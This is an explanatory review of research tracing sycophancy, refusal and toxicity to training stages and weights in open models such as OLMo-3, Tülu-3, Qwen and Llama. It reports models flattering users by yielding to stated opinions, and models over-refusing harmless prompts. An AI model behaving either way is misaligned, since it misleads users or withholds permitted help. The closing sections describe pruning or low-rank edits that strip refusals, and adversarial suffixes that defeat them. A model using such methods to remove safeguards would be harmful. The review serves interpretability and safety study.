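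In most of the lineages, models already gave in to users before any post-training, including the preference training that is often blamed for sycophancy and can reward agreement with the user. Sycophancy increased at different points in training across the lineages.

Late in OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, the developers introduced data containing instructions, and S rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first published checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT raised S from 0.10 to 0.27.

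Post-training then lowered yielding in the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B and raised it in the Think version, which developers train to reason at length. Each change was about 0.15 or less. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change in yielding from base to released model was 0.11.

Huang and Cai saw the jump in OLMo-3 7B when they labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" in plain text, which base models can follow. With the official chat template, the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check, so the jump cannot be confirmed in that format.

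### Measuring which questions a model yields on

Two models can flip their answers equally often but on different questions. After the opposing opinion in the peanut story, Hermes-3 8B's probability of flipping rose from 0.12 to 0.94, while that of Meta's Instruct model, trained from the same Llama base, rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

Huang and Cai call the full set of such effects, one for each of 240 stories, an item map. They compute it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the probability can't rise much on a story where the model already flips 95% of the time. In log-odds, a rise from 0.50 to 0.73 is about as large as one from 0.95 to 0.98.

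They then test how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map. Two maps could agree merely because the same verdicts are unstable without pressure, so Huang and Cai first predict the released map from the checkpoint's unpressured profile, meaning its answers after the neutral remark or after no remark at all. They add the checkpoint's map as another predictor and measure how much the error falls:

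I = 1 − SSE(profile + map) / SSE(profile)

SSE is the sum of squared errors on stories held out from the fitting, and I is a partial R². Here is an invented example with four held-out stories:

| Story | Released model's value | Predicted from profile | Predicted from profile and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 10 | 2 |

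Adding the map cuts the error from 10 to 2, so I = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A checkpoint scores 0 if adding its map doesn't reduce the error, and the released model scores 1 when it predicts itself.

### The item map forms late

These are the values of I for six released models, using the moral stories and the stated opposing opinion:

| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
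|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu-3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

The Allen Institute trained Tülu-3 8B from Llama-3.1-8B. For this model, its own DPO checkpoint removes 85% of the error the profile leaves, compared with 19% for the best sibling and 3% for the base. In both Think models, SFT had already set nearly the whole map, so DPO had little to change.

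The OLMo-3 Instruct models start from the Think models' SFT checkpoints, where the Think map was almost finished. Yet in the Instruct rows, no checkpoint on the Think route scores above 0.23 as a predictor of the Instruct model's map. The later Instruct training seems to have replaced most of the Think map.

The results were similar for 240 true and false factual claims, which are closer to honest reporting than moral verdicts are. For Tülu-3 8B, the value of I was 0.04 for the base, 0.40 for SFT, 0.81 for DPO and 0.01 for the best sibling. The OLMo-3 7B siblings predicted each other better on these claims, at 0.43 and 0.44.

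All these figures concern only the variation that the unpressured profile leaves unexplained. On the moral stories, a released model's own unpressured profile accounts for a median of 71% of the variation in how it responds to a stated opinion, so much of the pattern reflects which verdicts are unstable even without pressure.

It is also unclear whether preference optimisation has a special role. The DPO checkpoint is close to the released model in training, and maps can change a lot over short stretches. In most of the pretraining sequences that Huang and Cai examined, even neighbouring checkpoints predicted each other poorly (median I between 0.01 and 0.13). Any large late stage might reset the map. In OLMo-2 32B, most of the map formed during reinforcement learning.

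However, not all training resets the map. Five versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of their maps across all types of pressure. With the chat template, the range was lower, from 0.05 to 0.76. Huang and Cai say that data, objective and training length all change between stages, so they can identify the stage at which a change happened but can't isolate its cause.

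### Refusal after three kinds of fine-tuning

For refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each and compared the resulting models. The first was ordinary SFT on 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The second, reasoning SFT, added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines SFT with a penalty that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

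The first number in each cell below is the percentage of harmful prompts, many of them disguised, that got a harmful answer. The second is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Reasoning SFT | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
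| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Ordinary SFT produced the most over-refusal in all three model families while blocking the fewest attacks. In Gemma, reasoning SFT cut harmful answers to 7.9% with almost no over-refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction at every layer, using difference-in-means on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. All three kinds of training moved the direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also diverged from each other. In every model family, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. In Gemma, all three partly converged in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO fell slowly from 0.80 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in this way, and the convergence was weakest in Llama.

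They also measured the length of the direction relative to the average activation at each layer. In Qwen, this relative length peaked in layers 22 to 30 after SFT or ORPO, then declined in later layers. After reasoning SFT, it rose gradually through the network.

The directions were fairly stable when the prompts were resampled. Recomputed directions usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the originals, although this fell to 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models. This check doesn't show how much retraining with a different random seed would change the direction. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether 0.72 indicates a large difference. Even running the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice changed the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts from refusal to compliance.

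Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective, as well as the data, shapes refusal, but their experiment does not separate the two well. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. Ordinary and reasoning SFT use the same next-token objective, so the most consistent difference in the study, between reasoning SFT and the other methods, may come from the text the models were trained to write. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models also write their reasoning before they refuse, so whether they will refuse may not be determined by the end of the prompt. This could affect the direction measured there.

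Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's directions converge more because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model, but they did not test this. They also describe their explanation for the unusually long ORPO direction in Gemma's late layers as an assumption.

They also used activation patching to find the components with the largest effects on refusal. In Llama, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after SFT, and it suppressed refusal. After reasoning SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated regardless of the training method.

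The layers with the largest patching effects were not the best places to steer. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, steering at layers where the refusal direction was long cut the attack success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers with the largest patching effects cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%.

### Refusal-related values from stage to stage

Because Nguyen and colleagues applied each method directly to a base model, their results do not show what preference optimisation does after SFT. The research post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives some evidence on this from OLMo-3 7B Instruct. It tests each checkpoint on 43,960 questions that involve choosing between two values, such as respecting intellectual property and pursuing a goal. A judge model scores the answers, and a statistical model turns the scores into a ranking of 265 values.

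For some of these values, the example answers that express them most strongly are usually refusals. These refusal-related values rose during Instruct SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, then fell during DPO. They barely changed during reinforcement learning, perhaps because OLMo used only tasks with checkable answers at that stage. Since these values only correlate with refusal, the result is only indirect evidence about refusal rates.

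Huang and Cai's results for the same released model fit this timing, since DPO put most of its sycophancy map in place. At least in this recipe, searching only the SFT update for either behaviour would miss an important later change.

### How DPO bypassed toxic vectors

An earlier experiment on toxic language shows why dating a behaviour does not locate it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a model with only 355 million parameters. They wrote each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

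MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The weights of neuron i include a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the state x, and a value vector vᵢ, which is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promote insults and obscenities, then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

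Training barely changed the weights, including the toxic vectors, and every set of parameters kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But many small changes in earlier MLPs added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the states that activate the toxic vectors.

Some of these weights moved in the opposite direction to the offset they produced, because neurons that are nearly inactive in GPT-2 often have slightly negative activations. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by (−2, 0), its output changes by (0.2, 0).

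To check that the toxic vectors still worked after DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors for just seven of them by 10. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level. A search for weights that encode toxicity would therefore have found vectors that existed before DPO and remained after it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Lee co-authored. They tested how much of the reduction in toxicity came from lower activations in toxic neurons by setting the original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, roughly half of which moved the activations away from toxicity while the others moved them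 towards it.

Toxicity differs from refusal because these models were continuing text, not rejecting requests. Still, the experiments show that a training stage can change a behaviour substantially without changing any one weight much.

### From a stage to a set of weights

Tracing a behaviour to one training stage narrows the search only to that stage's update, which can change every weight in the model. The update's effect may also depend on earlier stages. For example, adding the DPO update to a base model that never went through SFT might not produce the behaviour, even if DPO completed it in the original training run.

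As a step towards locating the sycophancy map, Huang and Cai built hybrids that run the early layers of one model, the donor, and the later layers of a released model. They did this for OLMo-3 7B Think and Tülu-3 8B, which both have 32 layers, and measured how much of the released model's map each hybrid added beyond what the donor's own behaviour predicted.

The hybrids added 0.14 for OLMo and 0.26 for Tülu when their first 8 layers came from the base model, and 0.67 and 0.84 when those layers came from the model's own SFT checkpoint. The gains fell sharply when the donor supplied the first 16 layers, which suggests that layers 9 to 16 of the released model contribute to the map. That range is still a quarter of the layers, including all their attention and MLP weights. The low scores with the base model as donor also suggest either that the first 8 layers matter or that layers from different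 training stages work poorly together.

Steering the model by adding a direction to its activations changed how much it yielded but did not move its item map towards the Think model's. Removing a single direction left the map almost unchanged.

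## Transplanting weights between aligned and unaligned models

Huang and Cai's hybrids exchanged every weight in a run of layers. Zong and colleagues transplanted only some matrices, such as the MLP weights of four layers, from a safety-trained model (the donor) into a partner without that training (the recipient), to test whether those matrices are sufficient for refusal. They ran dozens of these transplants on two pairs of models and concluded that refusal depends mostly on MLP weights and is concentrated around layers 8 to 11. The first conclusion holds for the MLP weights as a whole, but these greatly outnumber the attention weights. The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is thin.

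### The two pairs and their prompts

In the Qwen pair, described earlier, the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have 28 layers. In the Llama pair, the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a 32-layer model that its developer fine-tuned on a safety dataset, and the recipient is Llama-3.1-8B. An attention transplant replaces the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer. An MLP transplant replaces the gate, up and down matrices.

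The Llama pair does not isolate safety training. Zong and colleagues mention that saferlhf_ultra_sft started from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's hosting page, Featherless' *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), gives the same starting point. The weight update in this pair is therefore a sum:

θ_donor − θ_base = (θ_Instruct − θ_base) + (θ_donor − θ_Instruct)

The first term contains all of Meta's post-training, not only its safety training. Meta's Instruct model already refused 98% of harmful prompts in Du and colleagues' test, so much of the refusal transferred in this pair may be unrelated to the safety dataset. Using the Instruct model as the recipient would fix this, but the recipient and donor might then behave alike on nearly every prompt, leaving little to measure.

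The harmful prompts came from TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, with 30 from each. The Qwen pair also had a larger set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A harmful prompt qualified only if the donor refused it and the recipient answered it. Zong and colleagues filtered the harmless prompts in the same way, so the harmless set consists of requests that the donor wrongly refuses and the recipient answers. A hybrid that refuses 33 of these 100 has picked up about a third of the donor's extra over-refusal, but it could refuse ordinary harmless requests much less often.

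### Attention weights against MLP weights

On the larger set, the MLP transplant refused 61 of the 100 harmful prompts and the attention transplant refused 8. For harmless prompts, the counts were 33 and 2. The MLP transplant also refused more prompts on the smaller sets, for both pairs. The smallest ratio was 2.7, on AdvBench in the Qwen pair, where the MLP transplant refused 27 of 30 prompts and the attention transplant refused 10.

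But these transplants differ greatly in size. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the dimensions of this Qwen architecture: a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, an MLP 18,944 wide, and 28 attention heads that share 4 sets of keys and values. Each head works with 128 numbers, so the keys and values are 4 × 128 = 512 wide. One layer then contains

attention: 2 × (3,584 × 3,584) + 2 × (3,584 × 512) ≈ 29 million weights

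MLP: 3 × (3,584 × 18,944) ≈ 204 million weights

Over 28 layers, that makes 0.82 billion attention weights and 5.70 billion MLP weights, or almost seven MLP weights for every attention weight. The next table shows each transplant's refusals on the larger set divided by the number of attention and MLP weights transplanted.

| Weights transplanted (Qwen pair) | Billions of weights | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful refusals per billion weights |
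|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 0.82 | 8 | 2 | 9.7 |
| All MLP | 5.70 | 61 | 33 | 10.7 |
| First 14 layers, attention and MLP | 3.26 | 24 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Last 14 layers, attention and MLP | 3.26 | 44 | 7 | 13.5 |
| MLP of layers 8 to 11 | 0.81 | 13 | 1 | 16.0 |

Attention and MLP transplants produced almost the same number of refusals per weight, though results on the smaller benchmarks were mixed. In the Qwen pair, attention produced more refusals per weight on TwinPrompt and AdvBench, and MLP produced slightly more on SGXSTest. The Llama architecture has 5.64 billion MLP weights and 1.34 billion attention weights, a ratio of 4.2, based on dimensions listed in *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of where instruction following is stored. On TwinPrompt, the Llama MLP transplant refused 21 prompts and the attention transplant refused 5, which is the same ratio,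 so the two were equal per weight. On the other two benchmarks, the attention transplant refused no prompts, so MLP led both in total and per weight.

Refusals per weight is a crude statistic, because refusals do not grow in proportion to the number of weights moved. A control of matching size would be better, and the Qwen results contain something close to one. The MLP weights of four layers number 0.81 billion, nearly the same as all the attention weights. Zong and colleagues transplanted seven such four-layer blocks separately, and the resulting models refused between 4 and 13 harmful prompts on the larger set. Transplanting the attention weights led to 8 refusals, in the middle of that range. On AdvBench, it led to 10, as many as the best block.

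Those two sets contain the same number of weights, but a block covers four layers and the attention weights cover all 28. A fairer control would transplant a random selection of about 2,730 of the 18,944 MLP neurons in every layer, where a neuron is one column each of the gate and up matrices and the matching row of the down matrix. This would match the attention weights in both number and depth. If several random draws gave around 8 refusals, size alone could explain why the full MLP transplant produced more refusals than the attention transplant. If they gave 25, MLP weights would matter more than attention weights even at equal size. It would also help to match how much training changed the weights, because a matrix that hardly changed can't contain much of the update, whatever its size.

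Even the unmodified recipient might also refuse a few of the 100 prompts on a second run, and correcting for this would favour the MLP. Zong and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. They also let hybrids write up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 when they filtered the prompts. Transplanting attention, the first five layers, the middle five or the last five gave exactly 8 refusals each, which is suspicious. If 4 of those 8 would have happened anyway, the rates per billion weights become 10.0 for MLP and 4.9 for attention. Running the unmodified recipient again would settle this and would take little compute.

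The same hybrids can also be used to test whether each component is necessary for refusal. A recipient with the donor's MLP weights is the same as the donor with its attention weights reset to the recipient's values, except that the embeddings and normalisation weights are also the recipient's. On this reading, resetting attention removes 39 of the donor's 100 refusals, and resetting the MLP weights removes 92. The attention weights transfer little refusal by themselves, but a good part of the donor's refusal still seems to depend on them.

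So the MLP weights are the ones to move when transferring refusal between two such models. We don't yet know whether safety training affects MLP weights more than an equal number of attention weights.

### How strong is the evidence for layers 8 to 11?

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers, giving seven blocks in the Qwen pair and eight in the Llama pair. They number layers from 0, so Block 1 is layers 0 to 3 and Block 3 is layers 8 to 11. To find good combinations, they used greedy selection, which starts from the recipient and repeatedly adds whichever remaining block raises refusals most, until none are left. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and the procedure added Block 3 first in all six.

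These are the single-block results behind those choices, as refusals out of 30:

| Pair and benchmark | Block 3 alone | Best other block alone | Sum over all single blocks | All MLP blocks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen, SGXSTest | 3 | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 10 | 9 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama, TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama, SGXSTest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
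| Llama, AdvBench | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |

Block 3 led the other blocks by at most a few refusals. In the larger Qwen set, it produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next-best block produced 11. On SGXSTest, it tied with four other blocks in the Qwen pair, and no block produced any refusals in the Llama pair. Zong and colleagues broke these ties by counting answers that were safe but not explicit refusals, so they chose Block 3 in these two searches for a different behaviour from the one they set out to locate.

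Margins this small mean little on their own, given how much the scores vary between runs. The best evidence of that variation comes from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. Zong and colleagues used it to compare the block orders from the three Qwen searches. All three orders end with the same model, the one with all seven blocks, yet its over-refusals came to 3, 3 and 6 out of 30. The difference must therefore come from sampling or grading, although the paper describes it as depending on the order.

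Block 3 came first in all six searches, which is stronger evidence than any single search. If the blocks were equally good and each search picked one at random, the same block would come first in all six only about once in 25,000 times, so something probably favours Block 3, at least slightly. This doesn't show that refusal is stored there. In the Qwen pair, Block 3 alone produced only about a fifth as many refusals as the full MLP transplant on the larger set. In the Llama pair, it produced 3 refusals across 90 prompts, against 42 for the full MLP transplant.

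The half-network transplants also fit poorly with the idea that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11 (Block 3). In the Qwen pair, transplanting the last 14 layers produced more refusals than transplanting the first 14, which include Block 3 (44 against 24). In the Llama pair, the first half produced 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while the second half produced none on either. The results for the two pairs therefore match on Block 3 but differ on which half of the network matters more. One possible reason is the confound in the Llama pair, since turning a pretrained model into an assistant may require changes in early layers that DeepSeek's model already had.

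Narrowing the transplant from blocks to layers did not locate refusal more precisely. In Block 3 of the Qwen pair, layer 8 alone gave 5 refusals on SGXSTest, compared with 3 for the whole block. Layers 8 and 10 together gave 7 on TwinPrompt, the same as the whole block, but 0 on SGXSTest. Zong and colleagues call this part exploratory, and run-to-run differences of up to 3 make the results hard to interpret. *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* gives some further reason for caution, since it found in activation experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that no single layer was necessary for refusal.

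### Blocks that work only in combination

The last two columns of the table show that the effects of the blocks are not additive. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, the eight blocks produced a total of 3 refusals when tested separately and 21 when tested together. In the Qwen pair on AdvBench, the blocks produced 47 separately and 27 together, as one would expect if several blocks can each trigger refusal of the same prompts.

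Block 6 of the Llama pair (layers 20 to 23) is the oddest case. Alone, it produced no refusals on any benchmark. When it was added last in the TwinPrompt search, refusals rose from 12 to 21, the largest increase from any block in that search. When it was added seventh in the SGXSTest search, refusals fell from 8 to 4. Because its effect varied this much, it makes no sense to say that the block "contains" a particular amount of refusal.

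Part of this could be an artifact of measuring the effect by counting refusals. Suppose a model refuses when some internal score reaches 5, the score starts at 0, and each of five blocks raises it by 1. Any four blocks produce no refusals, so the fifth appears to cause all of them, even though all five contribute equally. Real prompts start at different distances from the threshold, so refusals would rise gradually and then faster as blocks are added. A threshold like this can explain why the Llama blocks look useless one at a time.

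It can't explain why refusals fell after a donor block was added in five of the six searches. For refusals to fall, the added block must push some prompts away from refusal. This is plausible, since the donor's blocks learned to work on states produced by the rest of the donor, including attention weights that the hybrid lacks. A block that corrects for a strong signal from earlier layers might overcorrect when the signal is weak.

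Chance must account for some of the drops, though. On the larger Qwen set, refusals went from 13 with one block to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then down to 61 with all seven. With 100 prompts and scores near 60, the standard error is about 5, so a fall of 3 is not evidence of a real drop. The reported scores also come from the same prompts used to choose the blocks. At each step the search keeps the best of several results, which favours lucky ones, but at the final step there is only one block left to add. This alone will tend to make a six-block model look better than the full transplant. The falls from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt in the Qwen pair and from 8 to 4 on SGXSTest in the Llama pair are larger, but they need checking on new prompts.

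The rise from 13 to 29 is more convincing. It came from adding Block 5, which refused no more than 7 prompts by itself.

A six-block transplant might also reduce over-refusal. On TwinPrompt in the Qwen pair, leaving out Block 1 gave 9 refusals of harmless prompts out of 30, down from 11 with the full transplant, and increased refusals of harmful prompts. On the larger set, over-refusals fell from 33 to 23. But for the harmless prompts in that set, Zong and colleagues list a separate block order that leaves out Block 5 instead of Block 1, so the scores of 64 on harmful prompts and 23 on harmless ones appear to come from two different models.

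Greedy selection tests only 28 of the 128 possible combinations of seven blocks, and it can miss two blocks that work well together but do little alone. Testing all 128 would be feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model. The main obstacle is probably inspecting every answer by hand, as Zong and colleagues did. Four-layer blocks are also very coarse, at 0.7 to 0.8 billion weights each, and searching within Δθ for much smaller sets requires a score that is quicker to obtain than hand-labelled refusals.

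### Scoring a weight by the signal it restores

Sun and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by measuring an internal signal instead of the final behaviour. They studied instruction following, using six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Examples include writing only in capital letters and using no commas. They compared base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions at 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

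They first build what they call a vector anchor. For each task, this is a difference-in-means direction v, taken from the tuned model's activations on prompts with and without the instruction. They compute v at each layer and keep the one that best makes the base model follow the instruction when added to its activations. This layer was always in the middle or later part of the network. Let F(M) be the similarity between v and model M's activation at that layer. A component c, such as one attention head or one MLP neuron, then gets the score

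E(c) = average of [F(base with c transplanted) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.35 after the transplant, the component has closed 0.15 of the 0.6 gap, so E is 0.25. The base model might still write in lower case, and a count of successes would then give this component zero, as it did for most blocks in the Llama pair.

Transplanting a neuron replaces its gate and up columns and its down row. Transplanting a head replaces only its query and output weights, because several heads share the same key and value weights in many of these models, and replacing the shared weights would change every head that uses them. The transplants therefore don't test any changes that training made to the key and value weights, which may make attention look less important than it is.

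Testing every component in this way is slow. The 3-billion-parameter model has 229,376 neurons, and the full set took about 25 hours on three graphics cards. The 13-billion-parameter model took 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore approximate the numerator of E with a gradient:

F(base with c transplanted) − F(base) ≈ Σ Δθₚ × ∂F/∂θₚ

The sum runs over the weights p in the component, and the derivatives come from the base model. Computing it takes seconds. The approximation assumes that F changes linearly with the weights, which fails when weights multiply each other. In the earlier example, where training raised both a and b from 1 to 3 and the output is a × b, the approximation gives each weight a score of 2, for a total of 4, but changing both weights together raises the output by 8.

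The approximate and exact methods agreed less on the larger models. They shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model, but 53% at 8 billion parameters and 49% at 13 billion. The other neuron results rely on the approximation, so for the larger models the overall pattern is more reliable than any particular list of neurons.

### Components that originate, route and execute

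The same anchor also works for activation patching. Sun and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same prompt, then replaced one component's activation in the base model with the tuned model's. This transfers everything the component computed, including the effects of earlier layers, whereas replacing the component's weights transfers only what training changed in the component itself.

On the capital-letters task, the two methods picked out mostly different components. Activation patching favoured attention heads in the middle layers, and weight transplants favoured MLP neurons in early layers. Follow-up tests suggested different jobs:

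| Proposed role | Where | Removing them from the tuned model | Transplanting them into the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originate the signal | Early MLP neurons | Performance collapses | Substantial recovery |
| Route the signal | Middle-layer attention heads | Performance falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Execute the instruction | MLP neurons after the anchor layer | Performance collapses | Substantial recovery |

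The routing heads are necessary but not sufficient. They attended much more to the instruction's tokens than the matching heads in the base model did, but when Sun and colleagues moved the heads' weights into the base model, the heads had little signal to route. Because the executing neurons act after the anchor, Sun and colleagues used a different score to identify them, based on how close the next-token probabilities came to those of the tuned model.

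Some earlier work on safety patched activations rather than weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that patching the activations of about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety performance. *Alignment may be localized* shifted a base model's behaviour by patching in middle-layer activations from its tuned version. Neither result shows that transplanting the weights at those places would be enough to restore the behaviour.

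Sun and colleagues also transplanted the top 5% of heads and neurons together into the base models, which recovered a substantial part of instruction following. Components chosen by weight transplants did consistently better than those chosen by activation patching. Within the MLP neurons, the gate and up weights mattered more than the down weights. Post-training may therefore have had more effect on when neurons fire than on what they output.

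The early neurons behaved a little like Zong and colleagues' blocks. Removing a fairly small group of them made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron was responsible. The effects of the later, executing neurons added up more evenly.

The evidence that early neurons supply the routing heads is weaker. To test this claim, Sun and colleagues traced back from 20 important heads to the neurons whose weight changes most improved each head's input. On average, the direct method also found 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, and 54% to 57% for the best head in each task. This overlap is far greater than chance, but both methods multiply the same Δθ by a gradient, so a neuron whose weights changed a lot will tend to rank high in both, whether or not it feeds the head.

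In a more practical test, Sun and colleagues merged a coding model with an instruction-tuned one, using the component scores to decide how much each model contributed to each head and neuron. The merged model scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of the two models' weights. The scores evidently help identify which weights to keep, even if the three-role account proves partly wrong.

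### What carries over to refusal

Sun and colleagues did not test refusal, and they say that extensions beyond instruction following still need validation. The important components overlapped only partly across their six tasks, and the neurons they found for one instruction usually restored that instruction best, so there is no reason to expect the same neurons to carry refusal.

The method should transfer to refusal more easily than the findings, because the refusal direction already provides a plausible reference for measurement. An experimenter could transplant one MLP block from the safety-trained donor, run harmful prompts, and measure how far the recipient's activations move towards the donor's along that direction. For the Llama pair, this could rank eight blocks whose refusal counts are almost the same. It would also show whether Block 6 strengthens the refusal signal or only helps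 once the signal is strong.

The choice of anchor would matter a great deal. A direction that measured harmfulness instead of refusal would leave little gap to restore, because the recipient probably represents harmfulness already. The direction must also steer the model strongly enough. Sun and colleagues left out the remaining IFEval tasks because the vectors for those tasks steered the model too weakly. Sycophancy could have the same problem, because much of it lies outside the direction that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu examined.

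Zong and colleagues' transplants cannot show whether a block produces the signal to refuse or only acts on it, because transplanting either kind of block can increase the number of refusals. The Qwen pair's last 14 layers, for example, might turn an existing judgement of harm into the words of a refusal. If so, the signal that a request is harmful could start in weights that safety training hardly changed. Weight patching would not find those weights, since it can only identify weights that differ between the two models.

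## How few weights are enough to remove or install refusal

Zong and colleagues transplanted hundreds of millions of weights at a time, and no four-layer block accounted for most of the refusal by itself. Searches that pick single weights or matrix rows find much smaller sets of weights that affect refusal. In four Llama chat models, changing 1% to 3% of the weights removed most refusals, and another group added refusals to Llama and Gemma models by editing less than 5% of them. These percentages don't measure how much of a network is involved in refusal, because several different small sets of weights can have the same effect.

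### Separating safety weights from the rest

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out an early search of this kind in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, using the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to find the weights that matter for safety and for little else. A weight can matter for refusal without being specific to it, because a model needs general language skills to understand a harmful request and phrase a refusal.

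They gave each weight w two scores, both of the form

I(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

Here L is the loss on an example answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The product estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. The safety score uses the model's own refusals of harmful requests as example answers, while the utility score uses answers to everyday instructions.

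Within each row of a weight matrix, Wei and colleagues took the weights with the highest safety scores and discarded any that also ranked near the top for utility. Suppose weights 2, 5 and 9 in a row have the highest safety scores, and weights 1, 5 and 8 have the highest utility scores. The method keeps 2 and 9. (The paper calls these weights "neurons", although each one is a single entry in a matrix.)

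Zeroing fewer than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights in this way ended nearly all refusals. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model. When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and zeroed the weights with the highest safety scores, refusals also ended, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two options and three usually offer four, so this model had lost essentially all its measured ability. A model that falls to 0.5 has lost about two-fifths of the original model's lead over guessing, so "above 0.5" is a fairly lenient standard.

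The result also depended on how hard the test was. With under 1% of the weights zeroed, the model still refused most plain harmful requests. It almost always failed to refuse when the experimenters added a suffix optimised to defeat refusal, or sampled five answers and counted the worst. Both tests also left out the system prompt.

A second version of the search removes directions instead of single weights. For a matrix W, let Π_s be the projection onto the output directions most important for refusals, and Π_u the projection onto those most important for ordinary answers. The part to remove is

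ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

Multiplying by I − Π_u leaves only the part outside the utility directions. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5%, greatly weakened refusal. In one setting, the model answered 71% of plain harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. A low-rank change can alter every entry in a matrix, so removing 2.5% of the ranks can change more than 2.5% of the weights.

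Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer was garbled. They also set weights to zero instead of restoring their values from before post-training, which is a larger problem for locating what post-training changed. Zeroing a weight that post-training never touched could still stop refusals. The 3% are therefore weights that refusal depends on, and some may have had nearly the same values in the base model.

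They also tried choosing attention heads with probes. Probes on more than half of the 1,024 heads could separate harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes ended refusals less effectively than removing individually scored weights, so high probe accuracy was again a poor guide to the mechanism.

### Ranking the rows of a weight update

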